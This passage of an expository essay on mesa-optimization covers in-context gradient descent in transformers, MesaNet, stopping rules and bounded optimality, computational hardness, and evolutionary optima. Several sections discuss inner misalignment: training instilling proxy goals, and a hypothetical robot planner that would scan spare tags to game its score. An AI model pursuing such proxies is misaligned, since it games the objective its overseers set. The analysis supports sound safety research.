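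A short calculation gives the step size for long sequences. Because the coordinates turn at different rates, their effects on one another average out. For a coordinate with starting value $x$, the prediction is $\eta x^2$ times the true next value, so its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\eta x^2)^2 x^2\right] = \mathbb{E}[x^2] - 2\eta\,\mathbb{E}[x^4] + \eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^6].$$

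This is smallest at $\eta = \mathbb{E}[x^4]/\mathbb{E}[x^6]$. If the starting values follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, then

$$\eta = \frac{3s^4}{15s^6} = \frac{1}{5s^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\eta x^2] = \frac{s^2}{5s^2} = \frac{1}{5}.$$

On average, the model predicts one fifth of the true next value. A longer context does not help, because each coordinate keeps its starting size for the whole sequence and the optimizer never corrects for it. In regression on independent examples, by contrast, the sizes vary from one example to the next and average out, so a single step can come close to the right answer when there are many examples.

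The ratio of the prediction to the true next value varies widely around its average. A coordinate that starts one standard deviation from zero gets a prediction of one fifth of its true next value. At about 2.2 standard deviations the prediction is correct, and at 3 it is 1.8 times too large. Since large coordinates dominate the squared error, the model does better than the average ratio of one fifth suggests. Its expected error is $0.4s^2$, compared with $s^2$ for always predicting zero. Raising the step size to $1/s^2$ would make the average ratio exactly 1, but the expected error would rise to $10s^2$. The small step that training found is the best single step.

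The same optimizer succeeds on *sparse* starting values, where one randomly chosen coordinate is $c$ or $-c$ and all the others are zero. Every nonzero coordinate then has the same size, the learned step size is $1/c^2$, and the prediction converges to the true next value.

Simulations with 10,000 training sequences of 100 items matched both results. When Zheng and colleagues started from ordinary random parameters, the final parameters were somewhat different but the test results were the same, so the special initialization probably matters more to the proof than to the conclusion. The data assumption matters more, because they prove that training does not generally end in plain gradient descent if every sequence starts from a list of ones. Their simulations suggest that it ends in a *preconditioned* version, which rescales the problem before taking the step.

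### More steps from depth or from writing

Zheng and colleagues note that more complex models could overcome the limitation, since von Oswald and colleagues had already found that several layers of linear attention can take several steps. If $s$ is 1 and the step size stays at 0.2, the estimate for a coordinate of size 1 rises from 20% of the truth after one step to 89% after ten. But estimates for the rare coordinates larger than about 3.2 get worse, because each step overshoots the truth by more than the previous error. Preconditioning avoids this problem by bringing all directions to a similar scale, so that one step size suits them all. In the 2023 experiments, probes showed signs that deep transformers also learn to do this.

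A model can also take more steps by writing down intermediate results, called a chain of thought, and reading them back as input. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) proves that, in linear regression, a one-layer transformer that answers immediately can take only one gradient step and cannot recover the true parameters. With a chain of thought, the same kind of model can take many steps and recover them almost exactly.

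One layer is enough for some tasks, however. In *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025) study a task in which a model has to find an earlier "trigger" word in a sentence and predict the word that followed it. They prove that one-layer transformers of a suitable form can make the best possible predictions on this task, and that training quickly brings the loss to that optimum. Looking up a word doesn't require repeated refinement, so whether a small internal procedure is weak depends on the problem it has to solve.

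### A network that solves its inner problem

If a transformer's layers only approximate a least-squares solution, replacing them with an exact solver ought to help. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues built a language model on this idea in *MesaNet* (2025). At every position, each of its *Mesa layers* finds the linear model that best fits all the keys and values seen so far, with less weight on older ones. The layer computes this fit with the conjugate gradient method, which solves a system of linear equations step by step, choosing the direction of each step so that it does not undo earlier progress.

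They trained models with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters and compared them with other *recurrent* models, which compress the past into a fixed-size memory. Every model used the same data and overall design. At 1 billion parameters, MesaNet had an average perplexity of 13.79 over six collections of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Mamba2, a well-known recurrent model, had 14.58. Gated DeltaNet, which takes a single gradient step for each new token, had 13.87, the best result among the existing recurrent models. Solving the inner problem optimally therefore reduced perplexity by only about 0.6% compared with a good one-step method.

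The choice of inner problem had a much larger effect. An earlier version of the Mesa layer also solved its regression exactly but could not learn to discount old tokens. At the 400-million-parameter scale, its perplexity was about 23% higher.

MesaNet matched a standard transformer's average perplexity, predicting better early in a text and worse later on. On tests that require a model to recall a fact from its input, the 1-billion-parameter MesaNet scored 41.8%, compared with 40.5% for the best existing type of recurrent model and 52.3% for the transformer. The transformer keeps every earlier token available, whereas MesaNet solves its regression using only a compressed summary. The transformer also did slightly better on reasoning tests that need a long context and better on translation from examples, but MesaNet was better at unscrambling words.

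The exact solution takes more computation. A Mesa layer with $k$ solver steps needs roughly $k$ times as much arithmetic as simpler recurrent layers, and the standard setting was 30 steps. When the researchers instead stopped the solver at a set error tolerance, it averaged about 9 steps with no loss of performance. They still describe the extra computation at run time as the model's biggest shortcoming.

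MesaNet shows how much a model gains from better inner optimization, but its designers supplied the solver, so it is not an example of training producing an optimizer. Training determined only the keys, values and weights that define the problem to solve.

A lower inner loss does not even guarantee better predictions. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) examined networks designed to take gradient steps on a small inner network. Taking more inner steps at run time usually reduced the inner loss but worsened performance on the actual task, possibly because the rest of the network had adapted to the original number of steps. That is harder to argue for their second test, in which they retrained the networks with the inner steps reversed, so that each step made the inner loss worse. A language model's perplexity improved slightly,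 from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.6%. The surrounding parameters had learned to compensate for the reversed sign. The inner loss was therefore a poor guide to what these layers contributed, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the layers work as a learned form of linear attention.

### Is in-context learning in language models gradient descent?

The results so far concern small networks on artificial sequences, or layers that designers built to optimize. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes a far stronger claim about real language models. It argues that attention has the same mathematical form as a gradient update and that GPT models learn from a prompt by implicit fine-tuning, as if they had briefly trained on the prompt's examples. In the paper's experiments, learning from a prompt and actual fine-tuning behaved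 similarly in several respects.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that this conflates the claim that some setting of a transformer's parameters can simulate gradient descent with the claim that ordinary training on text produces such a setting. Proofs of the first claim usually rely on hand-built weights or on networks trained specifically for in-context regression. One well-known construction would require over 99.99% of the entries in some matrices of the language model LLaMA-7B to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse.

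Shen and colleagues also compared behaviour. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. This does not rule out methods that process examples one at a time, so they measured two of those too. They found that learning from the prompt and learning by gradient descent changed LLaMA-7B's outputs differently, and concluded that the equivalence of the two remained an open hypothesis.

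The words "equivalent to gradient descent" can mean very little, as a newer argument shows. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that a prompt changes a transformer block's output exactly as a particular small change to the block's weights would without the prompt. As tokens arrive, the implied weight changes form a sequence that can be written as gradient descent. But they acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way by choosing a suitable loss for each step. The description is informative only if there is some independent reason for the model to reduce the loss. In a simplified linear setting, they show that the loss can be ordinary least squares, and they report that the implied changes track fine-tuning in experiments with standard attention on linear functions.

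Other researchers explain in-context learning without gradient descent. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) identifies two mechanisms in language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed, while function vector heads encode the task compactly. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models the strategy a transformer learns as the result of a trade-off between loss and complexity during training. It finds that transformers initially favor simpler solutions that generalize, but can switch to memorizing their training tasks when this reduces the loss enough. Wider networks memorized more.

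In *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, Zhang and Xing (2026) argue that in-context learning is better understood as inference, in which a model updates its beliefs about a hidden process. They prove that on sequences with strongly correlated noise, a recurrent model that has learned this kind of inference outperforms any method that fits the context as if the noise were independent. However, their stand-in for a transformer does little more than average past observations, ignoring their order. The optimizer that von Oswald and colleagues found relates each item to the one before it, so the result does not directly count against that optimizer. The two accounts can also overlap, since under suitable assumptions about noise and prior beliefs, regularized least squares gives the most probable answer according to Bayes' rule.

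Results on linear attention may not carry over to ordinary transformers either. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, studied regression on examples that resemble their neighbours, as items in real sequences do. If the final question is unrelated to the examples, a set of correlated examples helps only as much as a smaller set of independent ones. If the question also resembles the examples just before it, the error falls, and it falls much further with softmax attention than with linear attention. The theory of linear attention does not capture softmax's larger improvement, so standard transformers may have better ways to learn from context than the models in the proofs.

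Language models do not extract everything they could from a text. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) applied gradient updates to the weights of recent models as they read a document. This reduced prediction loss by 5–20% in models with softmax attention, but by under 1% in hybrid models with linear attention. The paper's explanation is that the hybrid models' recurrent state already performs this adaptation. The updates did not help the models retrieve facts, so the gap is in predicting the text. This gap exists whether or not in-context learning is a form of gradient descent. How in-context learning works remains an open question, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models.

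### A weak optimizer with the right objective

In the one-fifth case, little, if any, of the error comes from the internal objective. A good predictor of the next transition should fit the earlier ones, and an exact solution would give perfect predictions. Training did not settle on a poor step size either. Nearly all of the error comes from taking only one step, so this is an unusually clear example of a search shortfall without a goal mismatch. The model is optimal among those that take one step from zero, though the proof does not establish whether another setting of the layer's full matrices would do better.

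The case supports the premise that limited computation leaves a system short of the global optimum, but not the further idea that training stops at "good enough", since the calculation contains no threshold. The model's error is still 40% of what it would be if it always predicted zero, because one step cannot reduce it further. Whether that is adequate depends on how the predictions will be used.

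A weak optimizer can also be more fragile than a strong one. Suppose training uses starting values with a standard deviation of 1, which fixes the step size at 0.2, and the model is then given sequences with a standard deviation of 2. Its expected squared error is now 5.8 times that of predicting zero, because the large coordinates overshoot badly, even though its predictions average 80% of the truth instead of 20%. An exact solver would be unaffected, because doubling every number in a sequence does not change the rule that connects them.

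Whether one gradient step counts as a search is debatable. The layer multiplies, adds and outputs the result, without comparing alternatives or checking how good its estimate is. The step could equally be described as a formula for a correlation. Repeated steps are closer to the definition of a mesa-optimizer used here, and MesaNet's solver, which continues until its error is small enough, is closer still.

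The larger difference between the transformer and the delivery robot is in their objectives. The robot's planner ranks possible actions by their consequences, and a better planner would send it to the basement to scan spare tags. The transformer's regression loss measures only how well a temporary model fits numbers that have already arrived, so influencing later numbers would not reduce it. The temporary model also disappears when the sequence ends. These experiments show that training can install a weak optimizing procedure. They do not show that training produces lasting goals about the world, or how well a network would pursue them. Networks that learned to plan in games are closer evidence on those questions.

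## When does it pay to stop searching before the best answer is found?

The one-layer transformer can take only one step, but many planners could search indefinitely and have to decide when to stop. Examining another plan uses time and computation, so a planner that stops at a good plan can do better overall than one that keeps searching for the best.

### A stopping example

Suppose that each plan the delivery robot could examine has a quality between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and that examining a plan costs 0.01. The best of $k$ plans has an expected quality of $k/(k+1)$, so the expected net value is

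$$\frac{k}{k+1} - 0.01\,k.$$

The $k$th plan raises the expected quality by $1/(k(k+1))$, so the ninth adds 1/90, or about 0.011, and the tenth adds 1/110, or about 0.009. Examining a plan subtracts 0.01 from the net value, so a robot that has to fix the number in advance should examine nine, for an expected quality of 0.9 and a net value of 0.81. Examining 99 plans would raise the expected quality to 0.99 but reduce the net value to zero.

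The robot can do better if it checks the quality of each plan as it goes. When the best plan so far has quality $s$, examining one more improves on it by $(1-s)^2/2$ on average, which equals the 0.01 deducted for examining it when $s$ is about 0.859. The best rule is to take the first plan above that level. The robot then examines about seven plans on average, and the plan it takes has an expected quality of 0.93, for an expected net value of 0.859. This rule finds better plans on average than the nine-plan rule and examines fewer of them, because the robot stops if it finds a good plan early and keeps going after a run of poor ones.

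The right threshold depends on how much value the robot loses by examining each plan. With a threshold of 0.5, it examines two plans on average and its net value is 0.73. With a threshold of 0.99, it examines 100 on average and its net value is slightly below zero.

Even under the best rule, the chosen plan falls 0.07 short of a perfect one on average. The robot therefore has a search shortfall relative to the global optimum, but not relative to what it can achieve given the cost of searching. Reducing the cost of computation would narrow the gap slowly. If the cost per plan fell a hundredfold, the best threshold would rise to 0.986, the robot would examine ten times as many plans, and the average gap would shrink tenfold, to 0.007.

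### Satisficing, bounded optimality and resource rationality

Taking the first plan that meets a preset threshold, or "aspiration level", is an example of *satisficing*, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed in papers of 1955 and 1956. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, that person may take it without looking at the remaining five.

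Satisficing is a procedure, and its definition doesn't specify how the aspiration level is set. A robot with a threshold of 0.5 satisfices just as much as one with a threshold of 0.859. The definition also doesn't settle whether a satisficer that can rewrite itself would remain one. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), accept that satisficing usefully describes how real people and organizations decide, but complain that it never became a general method for designing systems. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, with the rest of the design fixed.

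Their own proposal, *bounded optimality*, compares whole programs. For a machine $M$ that can run the programs in a set $\mathcal{L}_M$, and a range of environments $\mathbf{E}$, the bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $V$ is the average value of what happens when the machine runs program $l$. Russell and Subramanian reject several older standards. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, which no real agent can do, because working out the best action takes time. A "calculatively rational" agent eventually returns the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind would choose the right move but might take $10^{50}$ times too long. A third standard asks an agent to choose the best sequence of computations for each decision, but making that choice can be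 harder than the original problem. Bounded optimality avoids this regress, because any time a program spends deciding how to think already counts against its value.

Whether the robot in the example is bounded-optimal depends on its machine. If the machine can only examine a fixed number of plans and take the best, the nine-plan rule is optimal. This agrees with Russell and Subramanian's theorem that when each unit of time carries the same penalty, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its running time. If the machine can also compare each plan with a threshold, the nine-plan rule wastes resources.

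Whether to stop early also depends on the deadline. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a mail-sorting machine that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three reading procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the next letter always arrives after exactly ten seconds, the machine should run only the slowest procedure and achieve a quality of 0.7. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within the ten seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, for an average quality of 0.21. Running the procedures from fastest to slowest raises the average to 0.25, because the machine more often has some answer ready.

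*Resource rationality* applies the same idea to the human mind. According to Lieder and Griffiths, the resource-rational heuristic for a decision is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\Big),$$

where $H_B$ is the set of heuristics that a particular brain can carry out, $u$ is the usefulness of the result, and the cost is whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. Bounded optimality began as a standard for people who design machines. Resource rationality is a method for psychologists, who start from a task and a list of mental limits, derive the best heuristic and compare it with what people do.

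In Lieder and Griffiths's account, evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved this equation for people, who only have to apply the resulting rule. Similarly, training could give the robot a threshold of 0.859 without giving it the ability to calculate one. Lieder and Griffiths add that these processes are limited too, so they don't expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational. The robot's training could likewise fall short in the way described earlier, in addition to any limits on the search itself.

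Satisficing can meet these standards. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 proof by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which gathering information takes time or other resources. But a system may also satisfice because its training score has a threshold, as in the earlier pass/fail delivery test. If the score gives full marks to any plan above 0.75, a robot that accepts the first such plan examines four on average and gets a net value of 0.835, close to the best possible 0.859. Engineers could tell the two cases apart by making plans much easier to examine and training the robot again. The robot's threshold should rise if the score rewards quality, but stay at 0.75 if the score is pass/fail.

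### Can this kind of account justify any behaviour?

Critics object that a researcher can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing the right limits. In the stopping example, suppose an observer sees a robot examine exactly four plans every time. Four is the best fixed number if the penalty for examining each plan is between 0.033 and 0.05, so the observer can claim that the robot is bounded-optimal and that its penalty lies in that range. If the robot had examined two plans or twenty, a different penalty would have fitted equally well.

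Lieder and Griffiths reply that resource rationality is a "methodological device" for turning assumptions about mental limits into precise models, and that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They advise researchers to refine the assumed limits when predictions fail, but to stop after reasonable attempts, even if people still behave quite differently from the model. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that a good fit reached by repeated refinement is weak evidence that people make the best use of their minds.

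A better answer is to use the inferred cost to predict something new. If plan quality ranges from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, a robot whose cost lies between 0.033 and 0.05 should examine five, six or seven plans. If it still examines four, it is not adjusting its search to the stakes. Such predictions sometimes fail. For simple perceptual judgements, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, Bogacz and colleagues derived the amount of evidence that maximizes reward per unit of time. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more evidence than this before deciding.

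It is harder to invent limits for trained networks, because engineers can count the operations a network performs and know what penalties they applied in training. But finding the bounded optimum is still infeasible for any large system. Russell and Subramanian note that a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory could hold any of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and they do not try to identify the best one for chess. Showing that a system falls short of the optimum is much easier, because a single better program for the same machine is enough. Cui and colleagues found one when they improved a language model's mathematics score by changing only how they trained it.

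### How much should training leave to the model?

The effort of finding good actions can go into training, which prepares responses in advance, or into the model, which searches when a situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues describe the choice with a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has $P$ bits to spend on an environment with $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own policy. It spends $f(x)$ bits building a search procedure that contributes $x$ bits in whatever situation comes up. The rest goes into prepared responses and has to be divided among all $N$ situations. Training picks the $x$ that maximizes the total for each situation:

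$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. Each further bit of search then takes about $2x$ bits away from prepared responses, or $2x/N$ bits per situation, so expanding search raises the total optimization in each situation until $x = N/2$. With 10 situations, $x$ is 5 and the total is $975/10 + 5 = 102.5$ bits. With 40 situations, $x$ is 20 and the total is $600/40 + 20 = 35$ bits. Internal search supplies about 5% of the optimization in the first case and 57% in the second.

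A more varied environment therefore shifts work to the mesa-optimizer, but each situation gets less optimization in total. With 40 situations and no search, the total would be 25 bits, so the search helps but doesn't make up for the reduced preparation. At about 63 situations, building the search procedure uses up the whole budget, and beyond that the total stays at 31.6 bits however varied the environment becomes. If real training works anything like this, the environments most likely to produce a mesa-optimizer are also ones in which its behaviour is furthest from ideal.

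Hubinger and colleagues call many of the model's assumptions questionable. Real situations have much in common, so a response learned in one often helps in another. The number $N$ is also vague, since an environment may be very uniform in its broad features and completely random in its details. Another assumption is that building a search procedure takes the same effort in any environment, because search is a general method.

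Another weakness is that the model ignores the computation each search uses. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that computing power limits $x$, but their formula includes no penalty for computation below that limit. A blind search that examines options one at a time needs to examine about $2^x$ of them to supply $x$ bits, so 20 bits would mean about a million options in every situation. The model also assumes that training can reach the best $x$ directly, although training in small steps may never arrive at a good search procedure.

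The smooth shift from preparation to search comes from the choice of $f$, which nobody has measured for a real network. If each bit of search takes 20 bits of training, so that $f(x) = 20x$, all of the training should go to preparation for 10 situations and all of it to search for 40. The total still falls, from 100 bits to 50, so the general direction is more believable than any particular numbers.

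### Penalties on running time and the appeal of proxies

Engineers often want models that answer quickly, and penalizing running time favors responses prepared during training over search by the model. In the toy model with 40 situations, a penalty of half a bit for each bit of search lowers $x$ from 20 to 10. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. Giving a model memory instead favors search, because the model can store intermediate results and continue a computation later.

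If a network learns to search despite the penalty, the same pressure affects what it searches for. *The Inner Alignment Problem* describes a proxy goal as a form of *pre-computation*. Training selects an easily measured quantity that usually leads to a good score and builds it into the model as its goal, so the model doesn't have to work out the connection every time it acts. The post gives the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see any reason not to stub its toe, the child would have to realize that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can skip that reasoning and use the effort for something else.

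In the stopping example, suppose that predicting the beeps from a plan reduces the robot's net value by 0.01, while predicting the deliveries reduces it by 0.04, because the robot has to model what happens to each parcel. A robot that searches for deliveries should accept the first plan above 0.717, which gives it a net value of 0.717. A robot that searches for beeps uses the higher threshold of 0.859. If its chosen plans are worth 95% of their beep score in deliveries, its net value is about 0.81. Searching for the proxy does better in training as long as the proxy preserves more than about 85% of a plan's value. If both predictions reduced net value by the same amount, the robot with the right goal would do better.

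The advantage of pursuing a proxy depends on a stable connection between the proxy and the base objective. It should be larger in complex environments, where the connection takes more effort to work out and more proxies are available. *The Inner Alignment Problem* therefore calls a penalty on running time a "double-edged sword", because it makes internal search less likely but makes any search that does develop more likely to have the wrong goal.

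Shah, in the comment mentioned earlier, expected the same trade-off from anything that favours heuristics over search. Hubinger agreed in general, but pointed out that both problems seem to lessen if programmers write the search procedure themselves and train the model only to supply the objective.

### How hard is exact planning?

Even a planner with the right goal and plenty of computing time may be unable to find the best plan. For example, finding the shortest route through all the doors the robot has to visit is a case of what computer scientists call the travelling salesman problem. Twenty stops can be visited in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ different orders. The best known exact methods avoid checking them all, but they still take roughly $2^n$ steps for $n$ stops, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. That is about a million steps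 for 20 stops and $10^{30}$ for 100.

Deciding whether a route shorter than a given length exists is an *NP-complete* problem. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a quick method for any one of them would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, and therefore that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

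Planning in games can be at least as hard. Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026) lists deciding whether a player can reach a given level of *Super Mario Brothers* as NP-complete. Some versions are complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly a very long time. Other versions are undecidable, which means no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Bylander proved in 1994 that a standard form of general planning, in which a system chains actions with preconditions and effects, is also PSPACE-complete.

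Training doesn't obviously offer a way around this, although it can do a lot of the computation in advance. Researchers also widely believe a somewhat stronger conjecture, that no networks of reasonable size can solve NP-complete problems exactly, whatever their weights. If so, every network of practical size will fail to find the best plan for some large planning problems.

Settling for a nearly optimal answer makes the search easier only in some cases. Suppose the robot's owner wants to put as few sensors as possible at junctions so that every corridor has one on at least one end, and at most three corridors meet at any junction. A simple rule never uses more than twice the minimum number of sensors. But the list in Computational Complexity includes a proof that if a quick method could always come within about 0.7% of the minimum, P would equal NP. Guaranteeing a result that close is therefore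 as hard as finding the minimum itself.

These results all concern the worst case. By 2006, Applegate and colleagues had found a provably shortest tour through 85,900 points, even though no known method is quick on every set of points that size. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) notes that P and NP could differ while existing solvers and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". Hardness results show that a planner that has to answer quickly must fall short on some problems, but not whether it falls short in the building where it works, or by how much.

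### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many arguments about hardness relied on a more precise assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for $n$ variables to satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. The hypothesis was that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ time. This is stronger than saying that P and NP differ, which rules out only quick algorithms and still allows slower ones that take less than exponential time.

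AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, with a proof checked by the program Lean. The exponent in the new algorithm's running time is proportional to $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, which eventually falls below $cn$ for every positive $c$. A day later, Anthropic published *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of its internal models had found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. A month after the first announcements, Cook (2026) reported a simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

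Arguments that depended on the hypothesis have lost their support, though their conclusions may still be true. For example, the obvious way to find $k$ people who are all friends with each other in a social network of $n$ people takes about $n^k$ steps. Researchers had shown that this was essentially the best possible if the hypothesis held. That may still be true, but it needs another proof. The same goes for any claim that an AI system could never plan exactly in some domain because the hypothesis implied that the task takes exponential time.

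The new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem. A programmer can translate a routing problem into 3-SAT, but as Computational Complexity explains, the translation adds so many variables that it cancels the improvement. The algorithm will not speed up practical work on 3-SAT itself either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Computational Complexity predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers that engineers already use.

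P versus NP remains open, so the standard reason for expecting exact planning to be hard in the worst case still stands. But that reason alone supports a weaker conclusion than the lost hypothesis did. A method that took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps would not run in polynomial time, so it could exist even if P and NP are different. Yet it would need only about a million steps for a problem of size 400, which an ordinary computer can perform in well under a second.

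## What does biological evolution show about stopping short of the best design?

Natural selection improves complicated designs in small steps, much as training does, and it produced the human brain, which makes its own plans, so writers on AI often use evolution as a model of how a mesa-optimizer might arise. Biologists have argued for decades about how close selection comes to the best design, and a laboratory experiment has followed bacteria in an unchanging environment for more than 80,000 generations.

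### Peaks and valleys

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright compared evolution to movement over a hilly landscape. Each point on this *adaptive landscape* is a combination of genes, and its height is *fitness*, roughly how well organisms with those genes reproduce compared with others. Selection moves a population uphill because fitter variants leave more descendants. At a peak, every small change lowers fitness, so selection removes it, and the population stays there even if there is a higher peak across a valley.

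Suppose two mutations each lower a bacterium's fitness by 1% but raise it when they occur together. If each mutation happens once in a billion births, a population of ten million contains about one carrier of each at any time. A bacterium with both appears about once in 500 million generations. If one of the mutations were useful by itself, it would appear about every 100 generations.

Wright thought that species could cross valleys when they split into small groups, where chance can override selection for a while. The statistician Ronald Fisher doubted that there were many valleys to cross. In a 1931 letter to Wright, he guessed that with $n$ genes only about one flat point in $2^n$ would be a true peak. Dauphin and colleagues made nearly the same argument about neural networks 83 years later.

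### What holds organisms back

Besides valleys, a species' history can keep evolution from reaching the best design. The nerve to a giraffe's voice box runs down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up again, a detour of several metres. This route was short in the giraffe's fish ancestors. Each slightly longer neck needed only a slightly longer nerve, whereas a direct route would have required rearranging the embryo.

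Development also limits the variants available to natural selection. Adult centipedes almost always have an odd number of leg pairs, from 15 to 191, probably because the embryo forms body segments two at a time. If 16 pairs were ideal for some centipede, natural selection would have hardly any 16-pair variants to act on.

Improving one trait can make another worse. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* describes two types of the bacterium *E. coli* that have shared a flask for over 14,000 generations. One grows faster on glucose, while the other does better on what the first excretes, and no single type has replaced both.

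Genetic linkage, the tendency of neighbouring genes to be inherited together, prevents selection from acting on each gene separately. In the fruit fly *Drosophila miranda*, an ordinary chromosome fused with the Y chromosome about a million years ago and stopped exchanging segments with its partner. Harmful mutations on it have since spread along with useful ones, and a large share of its genes no longer work.

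Finally, the environment can change faster than a population adapts. Snowshoe hares turn white for winter on a schedule set mainly by day length, but the snow now melts earlier. Zimova and colleagues found in 2016 that hares whose coats didn't match their surroundings were up to 7% less likely to survive each week.

Only some of these constraints show that a better design was available. If no bacterium could grow best on both foods, each type may be as good as its way of life allows. The giraffe's nerve does show that a better design was available, because a shorter nerve would work but evolution never produced one.

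### Should biologists assume that organisms are optimal?

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of explaining every trait as the best solution to some problem. Their example was the mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice. Spandrels are the tapering spaces left wherever a dome rests on arches, but the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of dividing organisms into separate traits, inventing a purpose for each, and inventing another when that explanation failed. In their view, biologists accepted trade-offs as a limit on perfection but neglected chance, by-products and the constraints of body plans.

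John Maynard Smith had already defended optimality models in 1978. Such a model assumes a set of possible traits, a quantity that selection maximizes and a way for offspring to inherit the traits. He argued that biologists test these assumptions, not the general proposition that organisms are optimal. Geoffrey Parker and Maynard Smith developed the defence in 1990, arguing that if an animal doesn't behave as the model predicts, the model has probably left out a constraint, and the size and direction of the error may help to identify it.

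For example, Parker studied how long male dung flies mate. A male fertilizes more of a female's eggs the longer he mates, but each extra minute adds less than the last and delays his search for another female. This is a stopping problem like the delivery robot's. Parker's model predicted that males would stop after 41 minutes, and they stopped after about 36. In 1994 Parker and Simmons added the male's size to the model. Large males transfer sperm faster, so the new model predicted correctly that they would stop sooner than small ones.

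Gould and Lewontin were right that a biologist can always propose another constraint after a failed prediction. The new constraint has to predict something else, as size did for the flies. The same is true of the mental effort that psychologists infer from people's behaviour. Trained networks raise the same problem, because when a network does worse than a model of the best possible network, training may have failed, or the researchers may have misjudged what the network could do.

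### Eighty thousand generations in a flask

Fitness is hard to measure in the wild because the environment keeps changing. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors and gave them the same conditions every day. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium containing a little glucose every day and keep it at 37°C. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the next transfer, which takes about 6.6 generations.

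The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations. The frozen bacteria survive, so they can later compete against their descendants in the same flask. Relative fitness is the descendants' growth rate in that flask divided by their ancestors'. Couce, Limdi and colleagues report in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* that fitness in two of the populations had risen by about 25% after 2,000 generations and 50% after 15,000.

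The gains were clearly slowing, but a slowing curve can either approach a ceiling or keep rising forever. In 2013 Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted one curve of each kind to the average fitness $w$ over 50,000 generations, where $t$ is the number of generations:

$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t + 4431} \qquad \text{or} \qquad w = (1 + 0.00515\,t)^{0.095}.$$

The first curve levels off at 1.70. The second is a *power law*, which has no upper limit. On this second curve, each doubling of the time raises fitness by about 7%, so further gains take longer and longer.

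| Generation | Fitness on the levelling-off curve | Fitness on the power law |
|---|---|---|
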